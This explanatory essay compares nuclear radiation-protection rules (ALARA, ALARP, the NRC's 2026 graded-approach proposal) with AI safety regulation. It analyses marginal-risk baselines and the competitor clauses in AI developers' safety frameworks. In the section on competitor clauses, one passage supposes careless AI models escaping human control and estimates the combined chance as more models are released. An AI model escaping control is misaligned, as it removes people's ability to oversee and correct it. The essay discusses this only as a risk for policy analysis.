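On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which the duty to reduce exposure further would end. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it* that the Department of Energy, which oversees its own nuclear sites, eliminated ALARA from its radiation protection framework in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement. The department cited "economic and operational burdens". In June, its formal regulations, as published on eCFR, still required its radiation programmes to include ALARA measures.

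The NRC published its own proposal on 1 July 2026. It found no alternative to the linear model that was ready for use in regulation, and not enough evidence to set a dose below which cancer doesn't occur. It still proposed to remove ALARA from its rules, because of how the principle was applied in practice. NRC staff wrote that people had come to treat any available way of reducing a dose as compulsory, however small the gain, and that the duty often had no "reasonable stopping point".

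Many licensees spend far more to avert a person-rem than the NRC's own figure, but this may be because low doses are good for business rather than because the regulator demands too much. In its 2022 reassessment, the NRC attributed the higher value that power companies place on averted dose to labour costs and a shortage of workers.

The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", which requires specific precautions at set dose levels. Nuclear News gives the agency's example for workers: training at an expected 0.1 rem a year, individual monitoring at 0.5 rem, and special procedures for exceeding the annual limit of 5 rem. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if their five-year average stayed below 5 rem a year. For the public, licensees wouldn't have to analyse expected doses under 0.025 rem a year. Above that level, they could use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether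 to reduce the dose.

This would give the American system something like Britain's lower line, but set at a higher risk. Under the linear model, which the NRC still accepts, 0.025 rem a year carries a risk of about 1 in 69,000, roughly 14 times the risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable.

The expected savings are small. The NRC estimates them at $9.53 million a year for the whole industry, though it says it couldn't quantify every benefit. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that higher pay could cancel out the savings if workers came to see their jobs as riskier. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects a larger effect on new reactors. In the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, he describes designers trying to "hit a moving target" when they decide how much shielding is reasonable. A fixed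 trigger would help designers even if it saved existing plants almost nothing.

The industry doesn't expect doses to rise to the limits. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, said in the ABC News article *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) that plants would keep looking for ways to reduce doses. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned in the same article that parts of the proposal could still raise permitted doses, and pointed to the rules on radioactive emissions, where the NRC would raise its limit from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. The NRC estimates that this would increase the added risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 4 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000.

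The public could comment until 31 August 2026, and the NRC expected to finish the rule within months. The rule was still a proposal on 27 August, when NPR published *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

### Whether ALARA already balances cost

Defenders of ALARA answer that "reasonably" already limits the duty. The NRC took this position in 2021 when it rejected petitions to abolish ALARA, explaining that a licensee complied by taking reasonable measures and didn't have to reach the lowest possible dose. In 2026 it wrote that this description was still correct, but that a clarification wouldn't change how people applied the rule. So the two sides largely agree about what ALARA was meant to do, but disagree about whether anyone can get it applied that way again.

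Joslin and colleagues, who work on nuclear engineering and law at the University of Illinois, think it is possible, though they concede that practice has drifted towards "as low as possible". They argue that ALARA does not depend on the linear model, because a different estimate of the harm from low doses would change the price of a person-rem but not the method of weighing harm against cost. They propose that regulators use cost-benefit analysis to find the options whose benefits exceed their costs, and then choose the one with the lowest exposure.

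That last step can be expensive. Suppose one shield costs $100,000 and averts 100 person-rem, while a thicker one costs $550,000 and averts 110. At $5,200 per person-rem, both are worth more than they cost, so Joslin and colleagues' rule would favour the thicker shield. But its extra 10 person-rem cost $45,000 each, almost nine times the NRC's value. The 1975 rule for reactor waste systems avoids this problem because designers must add measures one at a time, starting with the best value, and each must be worth its own cost.

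Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, describe ALARA as an "obligation of means", which requires a licensee to follow a sound process and make defensible judgements but not to reach any particular dose. They think regulators should correct overcautious practice and keep the standard. They also credit the industry's safety record to the rules now under attack, and object that AI companies' demand for electricity is driving the change. The NRC does cite global competition in AI among its reasons for urgency. But the complaint about missing stopping points could still be right, whoever is behind the change.

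Some health physicists support parts of the proposal and object to others. Bahadori approves of ALARA at its core but thinks people have "consistently misinterpreted" it. He finds the proposal generally consistent with current science, although it leaves out important studies that support the linear model. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University, a member of the ICRP, favours a graded approach in principle. But she would give workers individual monitors at 0.1 rem a year, not 0.5, and doesn't see how the NRC can relax the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose. She also suspects some of the changes would only introduce "a different type of subjectivity".

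### What the duty would ask of an AI developer

Under an ALARP duty, an AI developer would have to do more than show that a model was below its risk or capability threshold. It would have to list the further precautions it could take, such as stricter filters, identity checks on users, better protection against theft of the model, or a slower release. It would have to adopt each one unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. It would also have to repeat this assessment as safeguards became cheaper or attackers more capable.

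The difficulty is in weighing the cost of a safeguard against the risk it removes. Under the hypothetical limit introduced earlier, a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose a model adds half that much, and a filter costing $1 million a year would halve it again. The filter would lower the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 40,000, averting an expected 0.025 deaths a year. At the NRC's $9 million per statistical life, that is worth $225,000 a year, so the filter fails a simple cost-benefit test. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to install it, because any cost up to $2.25 million a year would count as reasonable.

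But if the estimate of the model's added risk could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the filter's benefit is worth between $2,250 and $22.5 million a year. At the low end, even multiplying the benefit by 10 doesn't justify the filter. At the high end, the benefit far exceeds the filter's cost without any multiplier. The decision therefore depends far more on the developer's guess about the probability of an attack than on the legal test.

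Nuclear regulators had a milder version of this problem. In 1975 they didn't know what a person-rem was worth, so they picked a figure. An AI regulator could do the same for a death or a billion dollars of damage. However, a nuclear plant's operator can measure or calculate the doses the plant causes, then use the disputed linear model to estimate expected deaths. AI has no equivalent of the rem. A developer can count how many dangerous requests a filter blocks, but nobody has an agreed way to convert that count into attacks averted.

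British practice offers a partial way around this. HSE usually accepts that an operator has met its duty if it follows established good practice, so most operators never have to put a monetary value on a life. A similar rule for AI would make a developer justify leaving out a safeguard that its competitors use. In the spirit of Guerra and Khlaaf's obligation of means, it could also require the developer to explain which precautions it considered and why it rejected some of them. This should work reasonably well for cheap and familiar measures. It would help less with a costly step that no company has taken, such as delaying a model for a year, because there would be no established practice to follow.

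For those decisions, who bears the burden of proof could matter more than any disproportion factor. Under the British rule, the developer would have to show that the delay was grossly disproportionate to the risk it averted. If nobody can estimate that risk, the developer can't show this, and a strict court could require almost any proposed precaution. If the regulator instead had to prove that the delay was worthwhile, it couldn't do so either, and the duty would require very little.

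## The case that open-ended safety duties block safer technologies

Some critics say nuclear operators have faced an open-ended safety duty since the 1970s. An AI developer who had to adopt every precaution that nobody could prove disproportionate would be in the same position. The critics argue that operators had to keep reducing radiation doses without end, which raised costs until nuclear power was as expensive as coal. As a result, they say, utilities kept burning coal, which kills far more people for the same amount of electricity. If the critics are right, a safety duty with no stopping point can lead to more deaths by pricing a safer technology out of the market and leaving a more dangerous one in use.

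### How the cost could keep rising

Jack Devanney's *ALARA* gives the fullest account of how this would happen. Devanney is an engineer who has worked on reactor designs, and a fierce critic of the NRC. The account begins with the linear model. If every dose does some harm, no dose is low enough to end the duty to reduce exposure, and only the word "reasonably" limits that duty. Devanney thinks regulators came to read "reasonably" as "affordably", so they considered a measure achievable if a plant could adopt it and still compete with other sources of power.

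The cost-benefit tests described earlier eventually stop requiring new measures, because operators take the cheap and effective ones first and each further one averts less harm. An affordability test doesn't include the benefit, so it keeps requiring measures until the plant has lost its price advantage. The invented prices below, in cents per kilowatt-hour, illustrate this.

| What happens | Coal | Reactor before new requirements | Reactor after them |
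|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Coal becomes more expensive | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Engineers cut 2 cents from the reactor's cost | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Coal becomes cheaper | 5 | 8 | 8 |

In the last row nobody builds a reactor, because regulators added requirements when coal was expensive and didn't remove them when it became cheap. Devanney thinks this is roughly what happened in the United States after 1980, and that the same thing later happened to existing plants. Their running costs had risen above 4 cents by the 1990s, which was competitive with coal until fracking produced gas with a fuel cost of about 3 cents.

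Devanney argues in *There are only tradeoffs, part 2* that investors have no reason to pay for a cheaper and safer design, because it only gives the regulator more room to add costs. Devanney's evidence is that the thermal efficiency of coal plants rose from about 33% to nearly 50% in 60 years, while that of nuclear plants stayed in the low 30s. This is weak support, because water-cooled reactors make cooler steam than modern coal plants do, which limits their efficiency under any rules.

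Regulators also have little reason to stop. Like the drug officials described earlier, they are blamed for an accident but not for a plant that was never built. Devanney adds that American applicants pay the NRC about $300 an hour to review their applications, so approval ends that income. But Congress sets the NRC's budget, so a slow review doesn't directly make the agency richer.

Finally, requirements accumulate. In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, a chapter of the 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option*, the physicist Bernard Cohen called this "regulatory ratcheting". Regulators strengthened requirements they found too weak but seldom relaxed those that turned out to be stricter than necessary. Cohen also blamed rule changes during construction, which he called "regulatory turbulence", for forcing crews to wait or redo finished work. In 1987 dollars, labour for a typical nuclear plant cost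 $1,520 per kilowatt of capacity, against $660 for the best-run projects and $520 for a coal plant. Field supervision cost almost five times as much for a typical nuclear plant as for the best-run projects.

Regulatory turbulence explains Cohen's figures better than Devanney's affordability test does. The best nuclear projects had the same regulator as the typical ones, yet their labour costs were not much higher than those of coal plants.

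This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. A LessWrong review of *Safe Enough?*, a history of reactor safety, describes how designers came to assume that a large pipe would burst, the power would fail at the same time, and the most important pump or generator would then break down. Each assumption was defensible, but together they required a backup for nearly everything.

### How well the record fits

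The weakest step is the claim that "reasonable" meant "affordable". Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* (2025), an essay that largely shares Devanney's view, asserts that from 1975 the NRC withheld licences until an applicant showed that further shielding would make the plant unprofitable. But the rule that regulators adopted that year for reactor waste systems let designers stop when the next measure cost more than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. It is also unsurprising that nuclear power cost about as much as coal, whatever the regulators intended, because utilities don't order plants they expect to be much more expensive.

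There is better evidence that the duty had no stopping point in practice. The NRC's own staff said so in 2026. Devanney retells a story from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, where a badly drained fuel cask leaked storage-pool water along a road. The laboratory dug up a strip two feet wide and half a mile long and buried it as radioactive waste. The contractor then repaved the road with local slag that was naturally high in thorium and more radioactive than the material removed. This is only an anecdote. It shows people continuing to spend after the benefit had disappeared, but it can't show that costs rise to match a competitor's, because a government laboratory doesn't compete with coal plants.

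Nuclear safety rules can be relaxed. According to Works in Progress, the United States has begun to relax its requirement for heavy restraints on pipes in case they snap in two, though Britain hasn't. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) counts more than 25 new NRC rulemakings under the order that President Trump signed in May 2025. In Britain, a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton made 47 recommendations in November 2025, according to the UK government's *Taskforce calls for radical reset of nuclear regulation in UK*. But in both countries, reversing course took an instruction from the head of government, about 50 years after ALARA and its British counterpart entered the law.

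### The British filters

The best-known recent example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Japanese design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval in 2013. According to Works in Progress, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) demanded bulky and expensive filters on every ventilation duct in the reactor and turbine buildings, which meant redesigning the duct layout. The filters would reduce exposure by 0.0001 millisieverts a year, about the dose from eating a banana. Devanney reports that ONR didn't dispute the calculation behind this figure, in which the dose to the most exposed member of the public falls from 2.2 to 2.1 microsieverts a year.

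The regulators' documents support part of this story. *Nuclear Ventilation Codes and Standards* (2014), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), objected that several systems relied on bag filters instead of high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters. ONR told Hitachi-GE that it couldn't finish its assessment until the ventilation matched British "relevant good practice". The objection mentions neither a dose nor a cost. In a December 2016 assessment, the Environment Agency recorded that Hitachi-GE would fit HEPA filters even though the company had concluded that they would bring little benefit in normal operation.

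The benefit is small because HEPA filters catch particles, while the plant's main airborne discharges are noble gases, carbon-14 and tritium, according to the Environment Agency's *Generic design assessment of Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor* (2017).

On the linear model, a dose of 2.2 microsieverts a year carries about a 1 in 8 million risk of fatal cancer, already well under HSE's "broadly acceptable" line of 1 in a million. Suppose, generously, that 100,000 people each avoided 0.1 microsieverts a year for the plant's 60-year life. That comes to 60 person-rem, worth about $312,000 at the NRC's price per person-rem, or $624,000 with the disproportion factor of 2 that HSE uses for low risks to the public. It would be hard to justify redesigning a power station's ventilation for a benefit of that size.

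Reducing public exposure in normal operation was only one of three reasons for the filters. The Environment Agency's assessment describes their main role as catching particles in an accident. Works in Progress correctly replies that the reactor already had a separate system for accidents. That system had its own HEPA filters. The third reason was worker safety. In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Assessment of Mechanical Engineering* (2017), the inspector wrote that Hitachi-GE had added "safe change" filters, which workers can replace without touching the contaminated parts, to reduce their radiation dose. Devanney thinks these filters increase the dose, because bagging takes longer and a bag doesn't stop gamma rays, but neither side gives a figure.

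Much of the argument over ventilation was unrelated to the banana comparison. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Robust demonstration that the design of the UK ABWR HVAC system* (2016) lists 13 concerns, most of them about overheating, reliability and faults. The one about the filters was that their U-shaped arrangement would expose a worker to radiation from almost every side.

British regulators did not insist on every possible reduction in radioactive discharges when Hitachi-GE argued that going further was unjustified. The Environment Agency, which applies a parallel duty to use the "best available techniques", agreed that the company needn't develop a way to capture carbon-14, because the cost would be substantial and the benefit marginal. It accepted the delay system for argon-41 after the company argued that doing more would probably be grossly disproportionate, and found a similar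 argument about iodine reasonable.

Companies may not challenge regulators' demands often enough. Works in Progress observes that an applicant who does so is challenging the body whose approval it needs. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wrote in 2025 that the way people interpret ALARP encourages risk aversion and a reluctance to debate. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a law firm's summary of the final report, lists disproportionate decisions among the system's main failures, but it also lists weak incentives in an industry of near-monopolies. A company that can pass its costs to customers has less reason to contest a demand for a filter.

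Nobody in this dispute has published what the filters cost, so their share of the plant's price is unknown. The filters alone didn't stop the reactor. ONR finished its assessment in December 2017, not in 2019 as Devanney says, and Hitachi abandoned the project in 2020 after failing to agree on financing.

The case exposes a gap in the usual remedy, which is to set a level of risk below which the duty ends. Britain had such a level, and the public dose was below it, but ONR still asked for the filters because it was comparing the design with good practice rather than with that level. Under such a comparison, something one company chooses to do can become a requirement for the next. A later boiling-water design, the BWRX-300, already had HEPA filters on its ventilation when it came up for British assessment.

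### Old risks, new risks and side effects

The broader theory is older than the dispute over ALARA. Peter Huber, a lawyer and engineer, argued in *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983) that American law treats new hazards more harshly than existing ones. An agency usually has to prove that a product already in use is dangerous before restricting it, whereas the maker of a new drug, pesticide or reactor has to prove that it is safe before introducing it. Uncertainty about safety therefore favours existing products, even when a new one would be an improvement.

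The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky took the argument further in *Searching for Safety* (1988). In his view, people learn what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a rule that forbids trials without proof that nothing will go wrong also stops them from discovering safer methods. He thought societies should often rely on resilience, the capacity to recover from harm, instead of trying to anticipate every danger. The argument depends on mistakes being small enough to survive, so it works well for Plant A and badly for Plant B, where the first mistake destroys a city.

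Safety measures can also create dangers in the technology they are meant to make safer. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation* gives examples from reactors. Insulation that protects workers from hot pipes hides cracks from inspectors. Security checks can delay experts who need to enter during an emergency, as happened at Three Mile Island. Welding codes require workers to redo a joint with even a tiny void, and the second weld can weaken the steel.

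John Graham and Jonathan Wiener analyzed these side effects in general terms in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). They distinguish the "target risk" that a measure is meant to reduce from the "countervailing risk" that it creates or increases. The countervailing risk may fall on the same people or on others, and it may be the same kind of harm or a different one. For example, if a strict rule on reactors leads a utility to burn coal, people near the reactor are safer from radiation, but people downwind of the coal plant breathe more soot. Graham and Wiener wanted regulators to count both risks and look for options that reduce both.

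This argument supports counting more of a rule's effects rather than weakening the rules. Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected in 2002 that analysts who search for harmful side effects tend to overlook beneficial ones, such as when a safeguard against one danger also protects against another. For instance, an AI company that improves its security against weapons-related theft also makes it harder for ordinary criminals to steal the model.

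### Which steps exist in AI regulation

Some opponents of AI regulation draw on this history. Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power and argues that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whose book *Permissionless Innovation* builds on Wildavsky, has opposed licensing for advanced AI systems. Their warning is reasonable as a prediction about what AI rules could become, but mostly wrong as a description of existing rules.

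Few AI rules impose open-ended safety duties. The EU's Code of Practice lets a company stop reducing risk at a level it chose itself. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. The Code's requirement for "state-of-the-art" model evaluations comes closest to an open-ended duty, because the standard rises whenever the best developer improves its tests, much as British good practice did with filters.

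No AI rule bases safeguard spending on what a developer can afford, so savings elsewhere don't trigger new requirements. A regulator that adopted such a rule would have far more room to add costs than nuclear regulators ever had, because the alternative to an AI system is often a human worker. Safeguards could multiply the price of many AI systems before those systems cost as much as a worker's salary.

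Officials who can block a model have the same lopsided incentives as those who can block a drug or a reactor. But the EU's AI Office doesn't license each release in advance. Those harmed by a refusal could also more easily object, because AI companies and their customers know which model they are waiting for, while people who would have breathed cleaner air if someone had built a reactor don't know who they are. And where a company's own framework sets the limits, the company can loosen them without anyone else's permission.

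Huber's division between old and new exists in AI law, at least temporarily. Under the EU's AI Act, general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while newer ones must comply from the start. Models already downloaded may stay in use indefinitely. A burdensome duty on new releases could therefore keep some users on older models with weaker safeguards.

That would be a loss only if the new model is a safer substitute. A kilowatt-hour from a reactor does the same work as one from a coal plant, so it is fair to compare the harm each causes. A new AI model may refuse dangerous requests more often than its predecessor and still give more help to an attacker who gets past the refusals. The nuclear comparison fits narrower systems better. A self-driving car does the same job as a human driver, so a regulator can compare their deaths per mile.

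## Judging a model by the risk it adds to what already exists

A regulator can judge a self-driving car by asking what would happen without it. Supporters of a fourth view would judge an AI model similarly, by how much worse its release makes the world, given the models and methods people already have. They see little point in holding back a new model if an attacker can get the same help from one that anyone can download.

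The quantity they care about is marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total danger from an activity, whatever others do, while marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk in the baseline

The baseline is whatever situation the assessor chooses for comparison. The hypothetical limit in earlier examples was already a limit on marginal risk, measured against a baseline in which attackers had only the internet.

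### The case for measuring added risk

Added risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence about how probable they are. But evaluators can compare volunteers who have a model's help with volunteers who don't, without knowing how many groups attempt an attack each year.

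Comparing a model with existing tools is better for clearing harmless models than for measuring how dangerous a harmful one is. If a model helps an attacker no more than the internet does, it adds no risk, and nobody needs to know the baseline risk. If it doubles the chance of an attack, it adds as much risk as the baseline, which is still unknown.

Thinking about marginal risk can also show that a safeguard is useless. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a filter that blocks instructions readily available from another model. If attackers switch to that model, the filter averts no attacks, and no disproportion factor could justify its cost.

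The most contested argument is about competition. In version 3.0 of its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI could leave authoritarian powers to build it.

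Transport regulators use a comparable rule. The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Suppose the safest metro has one passenger death per 100 million journeys. A new metro may not do worse, and if it achieves one death per 200 million, the next must be at least as safe.

Under GAMAB, the baseline gets stricter as technology improves. If AI companies compare themselves with their most careless competitor, the baseline gets looser, because each careless release makes the next one easier to justify. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They see a closer parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that several already hold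 may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories work under strict oversight that AI companies don't face.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Assessors can compare a model with a world without AI, an earlier year's models, the company's last model, a competitor's model, or a skilled person. The table applies four of these baselines to one hypothetical model. With the model's help, the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is 22 in 100,000. The limit is still an added risk of 10 in 100,000.

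| Baseline | Yearly chance of an attack in the baseline | Added by the new model | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 in 100,000 | 12 in 100,000 | No |
| The best models of 2023 | 13 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 | Yes |
| The company's last model | 19 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | Yes |
| A competitor's more dangerous model | 24 in 100,000 | 0 | Yes |

The model is equally capable in every row, but it adds no risk in the last one because attackers already have something better. A company that picks its baseline after testing a model can probably find one that the model passes.

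*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates "pre-AI" baselines, such as the technology of 2023, from "post-AI" ones, which include the most dangerous models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers don't consistently specify which they use. Microsoft's 2025 framework, for example, compares a model with existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon's refers to "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include other companies' models.

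Meta's 2025 framework has an especially demanding test. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would meet that test. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

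### Ten small increases

Suppose there is no competitor, and the new model is the fourth of ten releases that each add 3 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack.

| Release | Yearly chance of an attack | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 10 in 100,000 | | |
| 1 | 13 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 19 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
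| 4 | 22 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 12 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 40 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 in 100,000 |

Every model is well within the limit of 10 in 100,000 when its risk is compared with that of the previous release. But these increases add up, so the fourth release exceeds the limit when measured from the start, and by the tenth the yearly chance of an attack has quadrupled. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic.

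The AI researcher David Krueger points out that a developer could also improve its models at the same pace but in smaller releases. A single release that added 12 in 100,000 to the risk would fail, but if the same improvement were spread over four releases, each would pass. The total risk can rise even faster if assessors look only at proportional increases, which their tests measure best. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 30% would multiply it by almost 14.

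A fixed baseline also has a weakness. Suppose the competitor's model from the earlier table is already on the market and can't be recalled because people have downloaded it. The yearly chance of an attack is then 24 in 100,000 whether or not the company releases its own model. The fixed baseline correctly shows that this total is too high, but holding back the company's model wouldn't reduce it. That would require restricting other models or strengthening society's defences, which one company can't do alone.

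Downloadable models make this problem permanent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, weighs the benefits of openness against its marginal risks. Because nobody can reverse an open release, it calls on developers to act at lower levels of dangerous ability than they would for a model they control. That caution also affects later models, because each dangerous model that people can download raises the post-AI baseline for all of them.

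*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Reporting both comparisons would help, because comparing a model with current models shows whether withholding it would make a difference, and comparing it with a fixed year shows whether the industry as a whole has added too much risk.

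### Anthropic's change of policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the absolute risk "below acceptable levels". For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it against persistent misuse and theft by non-state attackers.

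Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because the risk Anthropic added would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The original 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". The difference between the plans and the recommendations is clearest for models that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states would not become significantly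 more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to carry out ambitious security research, monitor its AI development closely and publish externally reviewed risk reports. It says it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in July and still listed as current on 2 December 2026, absolute risk no longer determines what the company must do, but the company still has to report it. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards and say so when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. If it finds the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what the benefits are, and what it has done to encourage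 regulation. When that reasoning plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

An appendix on competitors contains three commitments. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
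- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to. Yet its argument about competition describes this kind of race, which may well be the most likely case. Amodei describes the American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

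In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if others didn't keep up. It now starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if others do or if it has a clear lead. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and a report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptable but justifies a release won't provoke the same reaction.

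Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that the policy could easily be mistaken for a binding promise. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund largely accept this defence. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they would rather it be honest about its limits than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

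Events in November 2026 offer a small test of whether restraint puts a single company at too great a disadvantage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. So a company can slow down briefly without waiting for its competitors, but this is weak evidence about a much longer pause. Karnofsky thinks the security standards in the old policy's higher tiers might have required a pause lasting years.

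A simple comparison with competitors also leaves out a company's influence on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top" by making others copy its safety practices, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's approach induces other companies to race towards superintelligence too, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic's releases have produced some of the baseline risk, so subtracting the whole baseline understates the risk Anthropic adds.

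### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it sets stricter conditions than Anthropic's old footnote did. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay "more protective" than the other developer.

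That last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it may only slow one. Suppose ten companies each block 90% of dangerous requests, and one of them drops to 20%. If the other nine had clauses like OpenAI's, each could go down to 21%, provided it judged that this added little risk.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still said that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them. The company may also relax its protection against theft if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. This clause is the easiest to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. The EU's Code of Practice appears to allow this comparison for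 security measures, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the Code allows it for other safeguards.

A company that wants to use one of these clauses has to know what a competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work. In May 2025 Anthropic wasn't sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Anthropic would know less about another company's model, and competitors may keep details of their safeguards secret.

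Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards to a competitor's level keeps the risk of misuse constant only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, instead grows with the number of people who use a careless model. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If each careless model independently had a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 2% with two models and about 10% with ten, so the second careless developer would add almost as much risk as the first.

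### Krueger's objection

Krueger thinks marginal risk is the wrong concept for decisions that endanger everyone's lives. Suppose a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and its managers learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger argues that this obviously doesn't make their conduct acceptable, and that AI companies shouldn't be able to use the same excuse.

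The example is a weaker objection to limits on marginal risk than it seems. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year. If the dangers are separate, two have about a 21% chance between them. The second therefore adds about 10 percentage points, which any sensible limit on marginal risk would forbid even though the first already exists.

Krueger also thinks the concept undermines cooperation. Krueger argues that companies should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and that a policy that lets each company justify its risks by pointing to the others makes unacceptable risk normal. One reply is that developers such as Anthropic defend their work because they believe their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome, not because it adds only a little danger. Krueger answers that the objection is to the concept's place in official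 policy, whatever individual developers believe. Anthropic's policy does now include a formal procedure for marginal risk analysis, but Anthropic also writes that outside bodies should ideally judge whether every frontier developer's safety arguments are adequate. The disagreement is mostly about what a company should do until such bodies exist.

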